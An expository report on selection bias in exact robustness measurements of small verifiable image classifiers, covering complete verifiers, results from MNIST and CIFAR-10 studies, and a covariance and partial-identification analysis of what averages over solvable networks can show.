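# Selection bias in exact robustness measurements from small verifiable networks

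## What is an exact robustness measurement, and why can it be made only on some networks?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as the digit that the picture shows. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies a fixed function to the result. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network give the wrong label. An adversarial example is a picture that has been changed, within a stated limit, so that the network mislabels it. An exact robustness measurement finds an adversarial example for each picture in a test set or proves that none exists.

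Researchers can complete exact robustness measurements in reasonable time only on some networks. Those networks are often small and usually classify simple images, and many were specially trained to make the proofs easier. Findings from exact measurement therefore come from an unusual sample of neural networks.

### The quantities

The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single input value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, all at the same time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, common radii are 2/255 and 8/255, which equal two and eight of the 255 brightness steps used in image files. There are too many permitted images to test one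 by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even a radius of one step allows up to 3^3072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

Four accuracies describe a network's performance, each a share of the same test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Attack accuracy is the share on which a particular attack fails, with images the network already misclassifies counted as successes for the attack. Certified accuracy is the share that a verifier proves robust within its time limit.

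True robust accuracy is the one of interest, and attack accuracy and certified accuracy enclose it. A successful attack produces an actual adversarial example, so the image it breaks cannot be robust. A failed attack shows much less, because attacks are heuristic searches and can miss adversarial examples that exist, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Attack accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low. With certified accuracy it is the other way round: a proof is final, while a missing proof may only mean that time ran out. In short:

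certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

The gap between the two ends depends on the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured both ends on a set of MNIST networks. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the network's error and then moves the image back inside the permitted range. The verifier had 1,200 seconds per image. Some of the networks had adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples found by an attack. Others had certified training, which penalises a computed bound on the worst-case loss so that robustness is easier to prove. The table converts the paper's error rates into accuracies.

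| MNIST network | ε | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 99.04% | 95.90% | between 92.79% and 95.79% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | exactly 95.62% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | exactly 51.02% |
| One hidden layer of 500 units, certified training | 0.1 | 95.82% | 88.49% | between 69.19% and 85.64% |

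At a radius of 0.4, the attack overstated robustness by almost ten percentage points, an error that exact measurement is meant to catch. At a radius of 0.1, the results don't settle which of the two small convolutional networks is more robust. The network with certified training has the higher certified accuracy, 95.62% compared with 92.79%. But the verifier left 3% of the images undecided on the adversarially trained network, and if nearly all of those images are robust, that network is the more robust one.

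Some studies instead report minimal distortion, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification of a given input. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found it by binary search. They started with an adversarial example from an attack, whose distance from the original image gave an upper limit. They then used a verifier to check whether a closer one existed, and narrowed the range after each check until it was smaller than 0.001.

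### How a complete verifier works

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves an input robust or finds an adversarial example. It works on the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the smallest margin over all allowed perturbations is above zero, the input is robust. A perturbation with a negative margin is an adversarial example.

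Finding the smallest margin would be easy if the network were linear. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a very common choice for the fixed function inside each unit, makes it nonlinear. ReLU leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is "on" when its value is positive and "off" when it is negative. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard linear-programming software can find its minimum quickly. The problem is hard because different perturbations put the units into different states.

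*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual procedure, branch-and-bound. The verifier starts from the limits on the input and computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which some developers also use as a training loss. A unit is stable if its limits are both positive, so that it is always on, or both negative, so that it is always off. An unstable ReLU is on for some allowed perturbations and off for others, so the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, one for each state. It then recomputes the limits within each case, and they are usually tighter. It discards a case once the lower limit on the margin is above zero, stops if it finds an adversarial example, and otherwise splits again. If it has to split on every unstable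 unit, the remaining pieces are linear and it can solve them exactly, so the procedure always ends with an answer.

A very small example shows the steps. Suppose that the network has one input x, which a perturbation can move anywhere between −1 and 1, and that its margin is

margin = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each ReLU takes values between 0 and 1 over this range, so interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this limit is negative, it does not prove robustness. It does not provide an adversarial example either, because the output would reach −0.5 only if both ReLUs equaled 1 at the same x, and no x does that.

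The verifier now splits the range at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. For x between −1 and 0, the two terms swap roles and the lower limit is again 0.5. The margin is positive in both halves, so the input is robust. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the same split would give a lower limit of −0.2 in each half. The network actually reaches that value at x = 1, so the verifier would return x = 1 as an adversarial example.

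Better limits can make the split unnecessary. Bunel and colleagues describe a relaxation that confines each unstable ReLU to a triangle. In the example, it replaces the crude limit ReLU(x) ≤ 1 with ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, and likewise ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. These two limits add up to 1 for every x, which proves without a split that the margin is at least 0.5. Much of the progress in verifiers has come from limits like these, which are tighter than plain intervals and still quick to compute. An incomplete verifier computes such limits but never splits, so it can leave a robust input undecided however long it runs.

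A verifier can also hand the same cases to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng and colleagues encode each unstable ReLU, y = ReLU(z) with z between l and u, as four linear constraints and one variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, a well-studied type of problem with fast commercial solvers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a family of methods that combine logical search with arithmetic. It lets a trial solution violate some ReLU constraints temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only when the repairs keep failing. Bunel and colleagues show that this is also a form of branch-and-bound.

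"Exact" usually describes the network as a formula over real numbers, which is how the proofs treat it, but computers run the network with rounded numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, warn that the details of the arithmetic can determine whether an input very close to the decision boundary counts as an adversarial example. This matters for borderline inputs but probably has very little effect on a percentage over a whole test set.

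### Why some networks take too long

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that, under a standard assumption, the worst cases stay hard after small random noise is added to every weight, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

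Exact verification can take a lot of computation because of the splitting. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so with U of them a verifier may have to examine on the order of 2^U subproblems, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify*. Twenty unstable units can produce about a million cases, and a hundred can produce about 10^30.

These are worst-case figures, and Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Verification can be much easier in practice. The small convolutional network with certified training in the table has 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 were possibly unstable on an average image at a radius of 0.1. That allows more than 10^36 cases in principle, but the solver that Tjeng and colleagues used explored fewer than two on average, and verifying an image took 3.52 seconds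 in total.

The adversarially trained network beside it has the same architecture, but it had about 546 possibly unstable units per image and took 135.74 seconds on average, almost forty times as long. A third network, ten times larger but with certified training, had about 312 and took 46.33 seconds. Whether a verifier finishes therefore depends less on the network's size than on the number of unstable units and how many wrong labels the verifier can rule out early, and both of these depend heavily on training.

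### Where selection enters

An exact result applies only to one network and the inputs for which the verifier reached an answer, but most readers are interested in claims about neural networks in general. If whatever makes a network or an input easy to verify also affects how robust it is, generalizing from the measured cases introduces a selection bias that additional exact measurements of the same kind will not remove.

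Selection can occur in the choice of network, in how its developers train or alter it, and in which inputs the verifier finishes on.

Researchers choose a network before they measure its robustness. Carlini and colleagues wanted to test a published defence against adversarial examples, but in 2017 complete verifiers could handle networks of only a few hundred units. They therefore trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and applied the defence to it.

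Training and altering a network can make it much easier to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, started from an adversarially trained MNIST network. With an hour per image, their verifier proved only 19% of the first 100 images robust. They then trained with a penalty on large weights and deleted the smallest ones, and the verifier proved 89.13% of the full test set robust with two minutes per image. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%. The higher figure describes the altered network, however, and the original may have been just as robust, since a low certified accuracy can come entirely from images the verifier leaves undecided when its time runs out. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that brute-force enumeration is close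 to the best possible in how its running time grows with the number of inputs, and it also suggests using training methods or special architectures that guarantee efficient verification.

Even on a single network, the verifier finishes on only some inputs. When Carlini and colleagues measured distortion by the largest change to any pixel, the search for the minimal distortion finished in 38 of 90 cases on the ordinarily trained network and in 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained one. An average over the completed cases would therefore compare the two networks on different sets of problems.

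All three can occur together. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a benchmark of vision transformers. These networks normally have many layers, but the benchmark's designers used one with two layers and one with three. They trained both mainly on adversarial examples, adding a small interval-bound penalty for one. They then removed most of the CIFAR-10 images that a strong attack could break, along with those that a quick bound could already prove robust. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each network and gave verifiers up to 100 seconds per image. This is a sensible way to compare verifiers, which is the competition's purpose, but the share of those images that a verifier proves robust is not an estimate of either network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, let alone that of a full-sized transformer.

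## What has been concluded from small verified networks, and what did the authors claim for larger ones?

Two early studies used complete verifiers to draw conclusions about attacks and defences. In *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early version of *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured the robustness of one very small network with and without a defence. They argued that a defence's success on such a network should raise confidence in it at larger scale. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with up to 107,496 ReLUs, but nearly all of their networks had been trained in a way that makes verification easier.

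### An exact test of adversarial training

By 2017 researchers had published several defences that seemed to work until someone designed a better attack. Carlini and colleagues wanted a measure that no future attack could change, and minimal distortion is one. They tested a defence called adversarial training with PGD, as Madry, Makelov and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

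Their network had three hidden layers of 24 units each and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They trained one copy normally and another with adversarial training. They then picked ten test images arbitrarily and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make the network output each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 cases per network.

Each case began with the Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimisation method that looks for a small change to the input that makes the network produce a chosen label. The binary search described earlier started from the attack's result and used Reluplex as the verifier. If the attack's example lay at a distance of 0.042, the search needed six calls to Reluplex, any of which could time out.

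The experiment used two measures of distance. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, which the perturbation radius also limits. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Reluplex could not handle L1 directly, so the authors wrote each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x. This added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network that had only 72, and far fewer L1 searches than L∞ searches finished on the ordinary network.

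| Network and distance | Cases | Average distance, attack | Average distance, verifier | Average improvement over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L∞ | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 finished | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
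| Ordinary, L1 | all 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | all 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 4.5% |

Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack was close to optimal, since its L∞ distances were on average within about 12% of the minimum. But in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found, because the attack's first steps led away from it and ended in a worse local minimum. These large gaps also clustered by image. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the verifier improved on the attack by between 21% and 47%, depending on the target.

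The 12% figure covers only the cases in which the search finished. When a search ran out of time, the authors recorded the smallest distance it had found so far, which was often close to the distance the attack had found. The averages over all 90 cases therefore make the attack look better than the finished cases do. In the L1 tests on the ordinary network, the average improvement was 34.9% over the six finished cases and 3.3% over all 90. The authors considered six cases too few to support a conclusion.

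Their main conclusion was that adversarial training made the network more robust. On the 35 cases that finished for both networks, it raised the average L∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (They reported this as a 423% improvement, but the new distance is 423% of the old one, so the increase is 323%.) The attack came about equally close to the minimum on both networks, so adversarial training had moved the adversarial examples further away, not merely hidden them from the attack. To their knowledge, this was the first proof that a defence not designed to be provable increased robustness.

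### How the result depends on which cases finished

The figure of 4.2 comes from 35 of the 90 cases. Other ways of handling the timeouts give different answers, all computed from the same published averages:

| Cases compared (L∞) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 35 that finished on both networks | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |
| Each network's own finished cases (38 and 81) | 0.038 | 0.193 | 5.1 |
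| All 90, with the best distance found where time ran out | 0.061 | 0.203 | 3.3 |
| The 55 that did not finish on both networks | 0.075 | 0.227 | 3.0 |

The ratio of 5.1 is the least meaningful because it compares the two networks on different cases. Carlini and colleagues avoided this error by comparing the networks only on the 35 shared cases. This comparison is fair for those cases, but they may not represent the other 55.

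The finished cases are probably not representative of the unfinished ones. On the ordinary network, subtracting the finished cases from the totals gives an average best known distance of about 0.078 in the 52 unfinished cases, compared with 0.038 in the 38 finished ones. The unfinished distances are only upper limits, so the true minimum could be lower. But if the attack overshot by about 12% in these cases, as it did in the finished ones, the minimum would still average around 0.069. The two groups would have the same average only if the attack's distances in the unfinished cases were twice the true minimum. It seems much more likely that the search tended to finish when an adversarial example was close by. The adversarially trained network shows the same pattern, with averages of 0.193 in the finished cases and about 0.29 in the nine unfinished ones.

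The true ratio for all 90 cases could be higher or lower than 3.3, because both averages used to calculate it are upper limits. Binary search also produces a lower limit for every unfinished case, which is the largest distance at which the verifier had proved that no adversarial example exists. A reader could use those lower limits to put bounds on the ratio, but the published tables give only the upper limits. Adversarial training almost certainly helped this network, and the improvement was probably between three and four times, a little less than the headline figure.

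The results are also uncertain because the 90 cases came from only ten images, and the nine cases for each image are not independent. The uneven effect of adversarial training adds to the uncertainty. In seven of the 35 shared cases, it brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. Carlini and colleagues took this as a reason to test defences on many inputs, but left open how to choose a representative set.

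They also could not explain why the adversarially trained network was so much easier to verify. Its adversarial examples were further away, which should have made each search longer. They suspected that the network relied less on its ReLUs switching on and off, so they counted the units that changed state between each image and its adversarial example, but found no significant difference between the two networks. That count compares only two points, whereas a verifier has to account for every unit that changes state anywhere in the permitted region.

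### Exact accuracy on larger networks

Tjeng and colleagues had a verifier that was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimal distortions. This allowed them to measure accuracy over entire test sets and to include networks for CIFAR-10. Besides the four MNIST networks whose results appear in the earlier table, they measured these (again with error rates converted to accuracies):

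| Network and training | Data, ε | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | exactly 90.26% |
| Large convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.81% | 97.38% | 97.26% to 97.27% |
| Small convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | exactly 89.32% |
| Small convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | exactly 74.21% |
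| Large convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.3 | 88.84% | 80.30% | 75.81% to 75.88% |
| Small convolutional, certified | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 49.80% to 50.16% |
| Residual, certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% |

The networks with certified training came mostly from other researchers who had developed such methods. Tjeng and colleagues describe two networks as adversarially trained, but their appendix shows that both also had an l1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and so pushes many weights towards zero. They list the penalty there without comment, but elsewhere in the paper they recommend l1 penalties as a possible way to make networks easier to verify, so for the purposes of this report the two networks were not ordinarily trained.

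The only networks in the study not trained for robustness had two or three hidden layers of 20 units. The authors measured minimal distortions for these networks on 100 images.

They concluded that PGD misses adversarial examples, and more of them at larger radii. The small convolutional network with certified training gives the clearest comparison, because they tested versions of it at four radii. PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at a radius of 0.1, by 1.14 at 0.2, by 3.09 at 0.3 and by 9.76 at 0.4. It was especially likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the permitted radius. The authors point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie near that radius, where PGD would often miss them.

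The size of these gaps may not carry over to other networks. All four versions had certified training, each for its own radius, so the comparison changes the network along with the radius. Even when adversarial examples were equally far from the original images, PGD failed more often on networks trained for larger radii, so the training itself seems to affect how well the attack works. The authors had no adversarially trained network at 0.2 or above for comparison. They also used a single random starting point when studying which examples PGD misses, and it would probably have missed fewer with many starting points.

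They also concluded that incomplete verifiers give weak bounds on networks not trained for them. On the two small ordinary networks, the best lower bound on the minimum L∞ distortion was less than half the true value. Training for a bound did not fully close the gap. At a radius of 0.4, the best earlier bound certified 37.51% of images on the small convolutional network, although the true robust accuracy was 51.02%.

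Tjeng and colleagues claimed that their verifier could handle larger networks, but did not argue that their findings about attacks would hold for them. The verifier reached its time limit on only 0.31% of images for the residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, whereas earlier complete verifiers had handled only much smaller networks. However, only about 1,906 of the network's ReLUs were possibly unstable on an average image, and it classified just 27.07% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A wide network that Madry and colleagues trained adversarially for the same radius classified 87.3% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 45.8% under attack. The two networks are so different that an exact result for one is weak evidence about the other.

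### The argument from small data to large

Carlini and colleagues argued that a defence that fails on large, difficult data will probably also fail on small, simple data. Proving that a defence succeeds on the small data should therefore raise confidence that it will also succeed at scale.

The strength of this probabilistic argument depends on how often its premise holds. Suppose that a defence initially has a 50% chance of working at scale, and that any defence that works at scale also works on MNIST. If 90% of the defences that fail at scale also fail on MNIST, success on MNIST raises the odds that the defence works at scale from 1:1 to 10:1. If only half of them fail on MNIST, the odds rise to 2:1. Exact verification makes the MNIST result certain but provides no information about what share of the defences that fail at scale also fail on MNIST.

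The authors wrote that their results hold only for the networks and inputs they had tested, and offered them as a source of intuition about the attack and the defence. They expected better verifiers to remove the limit on network size. They also suggested that people who need a network for a safety-critical use could design it to be easy to verify. Selection bias is not a concern for those people, because they measure the same network they will use.

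### Does a defence that fails on CIFAR-10 also fail on MNIST?

A few months earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had produced some of the best evidence on the premise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* studied ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, several of them on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It tested attackers who did not know about the detector and attackers who designed their attack to evade it. On the undefended MNIST network, the attack needed an average L2 distance (the straight-line distance between two images) of 2.05.

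| Detection method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with an extra class for adversarial examples | Caught 98.5% of unaware attacks; aware attackers needed a distance of 2.26 | Caught 70%, with false alarms on 40% of normal images; aware attackers needed less than 5% more distance |
| Principal components of the pixels | Caught unaware attacks | No detectable difference between normal and adversarial images |
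| Kernel density estimation | Caught unaware attacks; aware attackers needed 3.81 | Rated 80% of adversarial examples as more normal than the originals |
| Dropout randomisation | Caught 75% of unaware attacks; aware attackers needed 3.68 | Caught 95%; aware attackers needed about five times the distance |
| Principal components of hidden layers | Caught 62%, with 37% false alarms | Caught 56%, with 40% false alarms |

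Attackers who knew about the methods could evade all ten. If success means stopping a determined attacker, all ten failed on the data Carlini and Wagner tested them on, and the premise holds. But Carlini and colleagues measured adversarial training by how much it increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the premise is much less well supported by that standard.

Kernel density estimation is the clearest counterexample. It compares the network's internal values for a new image with those for training images of the same class, and rejects images that look unusual. On MNIST, attackers who knew about this defence had to change images by an 86% greater distance, and Carlini and Wagner called it the most effective defence on that dataset, but it was useless on CIFAR-10. Dropout randomisation, which switches off random units and checks whether the network's answer changes, was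 slightly less effective than kernel density estimation on MNIST but by far the best method on CIFAR-10, so ranking the two on MNIST would have led a researcher to choose the wrong one for CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner traced one of the differences to the empty borders of MNIST images. The detector based on the principal components of the pixels looks for unusual values in directions where normal images hardly vary. In MNIST, those directions consist mostly of pixels near the edge, which are almost always exactly zero because the digits sit in the middle. Attacks that ignore the detector tend to change those pixels slightly, which lets the detector catch them. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border. The authors recommended against evaluating any defence on MNIST alone.

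These distances came from attacks, so they are upper limits on the true minimum. The methods also reject suspicious images, whereas adversarial training tries to classify them correctly. The comparison is therefore indirect evidence about adversarial training, the defence that Carlini and colleagues verified.

Later work on generative classifiers supports the same conclusion. These networks estimate how probable an image is under each class, choose the most probable class, and can reject images that seem improbable under all of them. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST for such a classifier. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) then trained a different type of generative classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10.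 They used the boundary attack, which starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original, and adapted it to avoid rejection. The attack never succeeded on MNIST within an L2 distance of 1.5, but it always succeeded on CIFAR-10 within a distance of 33/255, or about 0.13.

Fetaya and colleagues attribute this to the probability their network assigned to blends of two images. It assigned a blend of two MNIST digits a far lower probability than a real digit, so the attack had to cross a region where the detector would reject it. But it assigned blends of CIFAR-10 photographs a higher probability than the real images.

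However, the robustness on MNIST was only relative. The original boundary attack, which was not designed to avoid rejection, still got past both the classifier and the detector on 36% to 43% of MNIST images. The adapted version's failure there is better evidence of a weakness in that attack than of robustness in the network.

### Why MNIST may be a special case for adversarial training

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives a more specific reason for doubt in the case of adversarial training. It points out that robustness to L∞ changes has a simple solution on MNIST because the images are almost black and white. In an average image, over 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8.

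If a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the network reads it, a change of at most 0.3 can alter the rounded value only when the original pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.8. On an average image, an attacker can change only about 47 of the 784 rounded pixels. Tramèr and colleagues rounded the inputs of a standard convolutional network that had no adversarial training, and an iterative attack with full knowledge of the network caused at most 11.4% error. They described this as similar to the robustness of the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. The attack may underestimate the error because rounding also removes the gradients that such attacks follow, but the limit on how many rounded pixels can change holds for any attack.

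Adversarial training can produce networks that threshold their input pixels without having this step built in. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites evidence that robust MNIST networks learn filters that do this. In the paper's own experiments, networks with such filters added by hand needed significantly less training data to become robust on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no similarly simple procedure for ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs.

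If thresholding explains much of the benefit on MNIST, a proof that adversarial training works there is weak evidence that it works on photographs. This may not apply to the network that Carlini and colleagues verified. Its first layer had only 24 units, each connected to the whole image, so it could not have thresholded each of the 784 pixels separately, and its improvement must have come at least partly from something else. The tiny network and the larger MNIST networks may therefore have become robust in different ways.

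The choice of data affects robustness even when the architecture stays the same. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three architectures, from a fully connected network to the 50-layer ResNet50, each trained separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST versions were more robust at every training stage examined, except that the two ResNet50 versions were equally robust after the first pass through the data. A verifier that could handle much larger networks, but only on MNIST, would therefore remove only part of the selection bias.

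### What happened to adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training, the defence that Carlini and colleagues verified, held up on harder data. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on denying the attacker useful gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for adversarial training, which kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

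Madry and colleagues had themselves reported a similar accuracy. Adversarial training raised their wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, while its clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. They described their MNIST networks as very robust and acknowledged that the CIFAR-10 networks had not reached the same level. As far as attacks can show, then, adversarial training also improved robustness on CIFAR-10, in line with the direction of the verified result. These studies give no figure comparable to the factor of 4.2, because they measured accuracy at a fixed radius and could not compute minimal distortions.

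One success cannot establish how often the premise holds, and Athalye and colleagues did not test it, because when a defence's designers claimed that it worked on both MNIST and another dataset, they attacked it only on the larger one. Their results do include one suggestive pair. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend share nearly the same idea of replacing each input with a similar image from a generative model before classifying it. PixelDefend fell to 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Defense-GAN, which they attacked on MNIST because its designers did not claim security on CIFAR-10, was the defence they broke only partially, and it kept 55% accuracy. The two differed in their generative models and in the distances allowed, and Athalye and colleagues attributed Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy to imperfections that happened to hinder the attack. They also noted that earlier researchers had found adversarial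 training difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet.

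## When does measuring only solvable networks bias a result?

An average over solvable networks is biased if those networks are more or less robust than the ones a verifier cannot finish. It can be biased this way even though the benefit of adversarial training seems to have carried over from a tiny verified network to much larger ones.

### The covariance formula

Take any fixed population of networks. Let R be a network's true robust accuracy, and let V be 1 if a verifier can measure it exactly and 0 if not. Researchers can compute E[R | V = 1], the average over the solvable networks, but they usually want E[R], the average over all of them. The difference is

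E[R | V = 1] − E[R] = Cov(R, V) / P(V = 1)

Here P(V = 1) is the share of networks that are solvable. The covariance Cov(R, V) is positive if solvable networks tend to be more robust than the rest and negative if they tend to be less robust.

Multiplying R by V gives zero for every unsolved network, so E[R | V = 1] = E[RV] / P(V = 1). Since P(V = 1) = E[V], subtracting E[R] leaves (E[RV] − E[R]·E[V]) / P(V = 1). The numerator is the covariance of R and V.

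*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) used this identity to study surveys that only some people answer. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample was obtained.

Suppose a verifier can solve four networks out of ten. Those four have an average robust accuracy of 60%, and the other six average 70%. The true average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66%, so the measured average of 60% is six points too low. The formula gives the same answer. E[RV] is 24 and E[R]·E[V] is 26.4, so the covariance is −2.4, and dividing by E[V] = 0.4 gives −6.

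The bias also equals the share of unsolved networks times the gap between the two groups, which here is 0.6 × (60 − 70) = −6 points. It is zero only when both groups have the same average, meaning R and V are uncorrelated. If only one network in a hundred were solvable, the same ten-point gap would cause a bias of −9.9 points.

Even a very weak correlation can matter when the sample is a small part of the population. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump in the 2016 US election and reporting it in survey data. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate of Trump's vote share no better than one from a random sample of about 400.

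R can stand for any other quantity, such as the number of points by which an attack overstates robustness. The bias has to be worked out separately for each quantity because, as Meng points out, data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. For example, solvable networks might be as robust as the rest on average, yet PGD might miss unusually many adversarial examples on them.

### What can be said without assumptions

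The formula cannot correct the bias in a real study, because the covariance depends on the robustness of the networks that the verifier could not solve. But the robust accuracy of those networks must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits the overall average. Economists call this approach of reporting the whole range of values that the data allow partial identification, and Manski (2026) describes it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

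In the example, the average over all ten networks could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. It is 24% if the six unsolved networks have no robustness (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 0) and 84% if they are perfectly robust (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100). The range is 60 points wide because 60% of the networks are unsolved.

Attacks and partial proofs can narrow this range. If average accuracy under attack on the six networks is 75%, their average true robust accuracy cannot be higher, so the upper limit falls to 24 + 0.6 × 75 = 69%. If the verifier proves an average of 30% of images robust on the six networks before time runs out, the lower limit rises to 24 + 0.6 × 30 = 42%.

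*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. For the ten networks, such a report would look like this:

| Information used | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Exact results for four networks | 24% | 84% |
| Also attacks on the other six | 24% | 69% |
| Also partial proofs for the other six | 42% | 69% |
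| Also the assumption that the six are like the four | 60% | 60% |

The first three rows rest only on measurements. The last row also assumes that the data are missing at random, meaning that whether a verifier can solve a network is unrelated to how robust the network is. This gives a single number, which is wrong because the true average is 66%. Anyone who reports the average over solved networks as the average for all networks is making this assumption, usually without stating it. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

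The ranges can be very wide in practice. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a general-purpose mixed-integer solver on three fully connected MNIST networks. It used ten images and radii from 0.001 to 0.4, with extra tests close to the radius at which the answer changes, and allowed an hour per test. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts, with timeouts and a few software errors treated as undecided.

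| Network | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided | Robust share of decided tests | Possible robust share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 146 | 91% | 40% to 96% |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 139 | 82% | 42% to 91% |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 100% | 25% to 100% |

Bosman and colleagues report that most of the tests in which they expected an adversarial example timed out, so the undecided tests clearly differ from the decided ones. Counting only the decided tests would make the third network seem perfectly robust.

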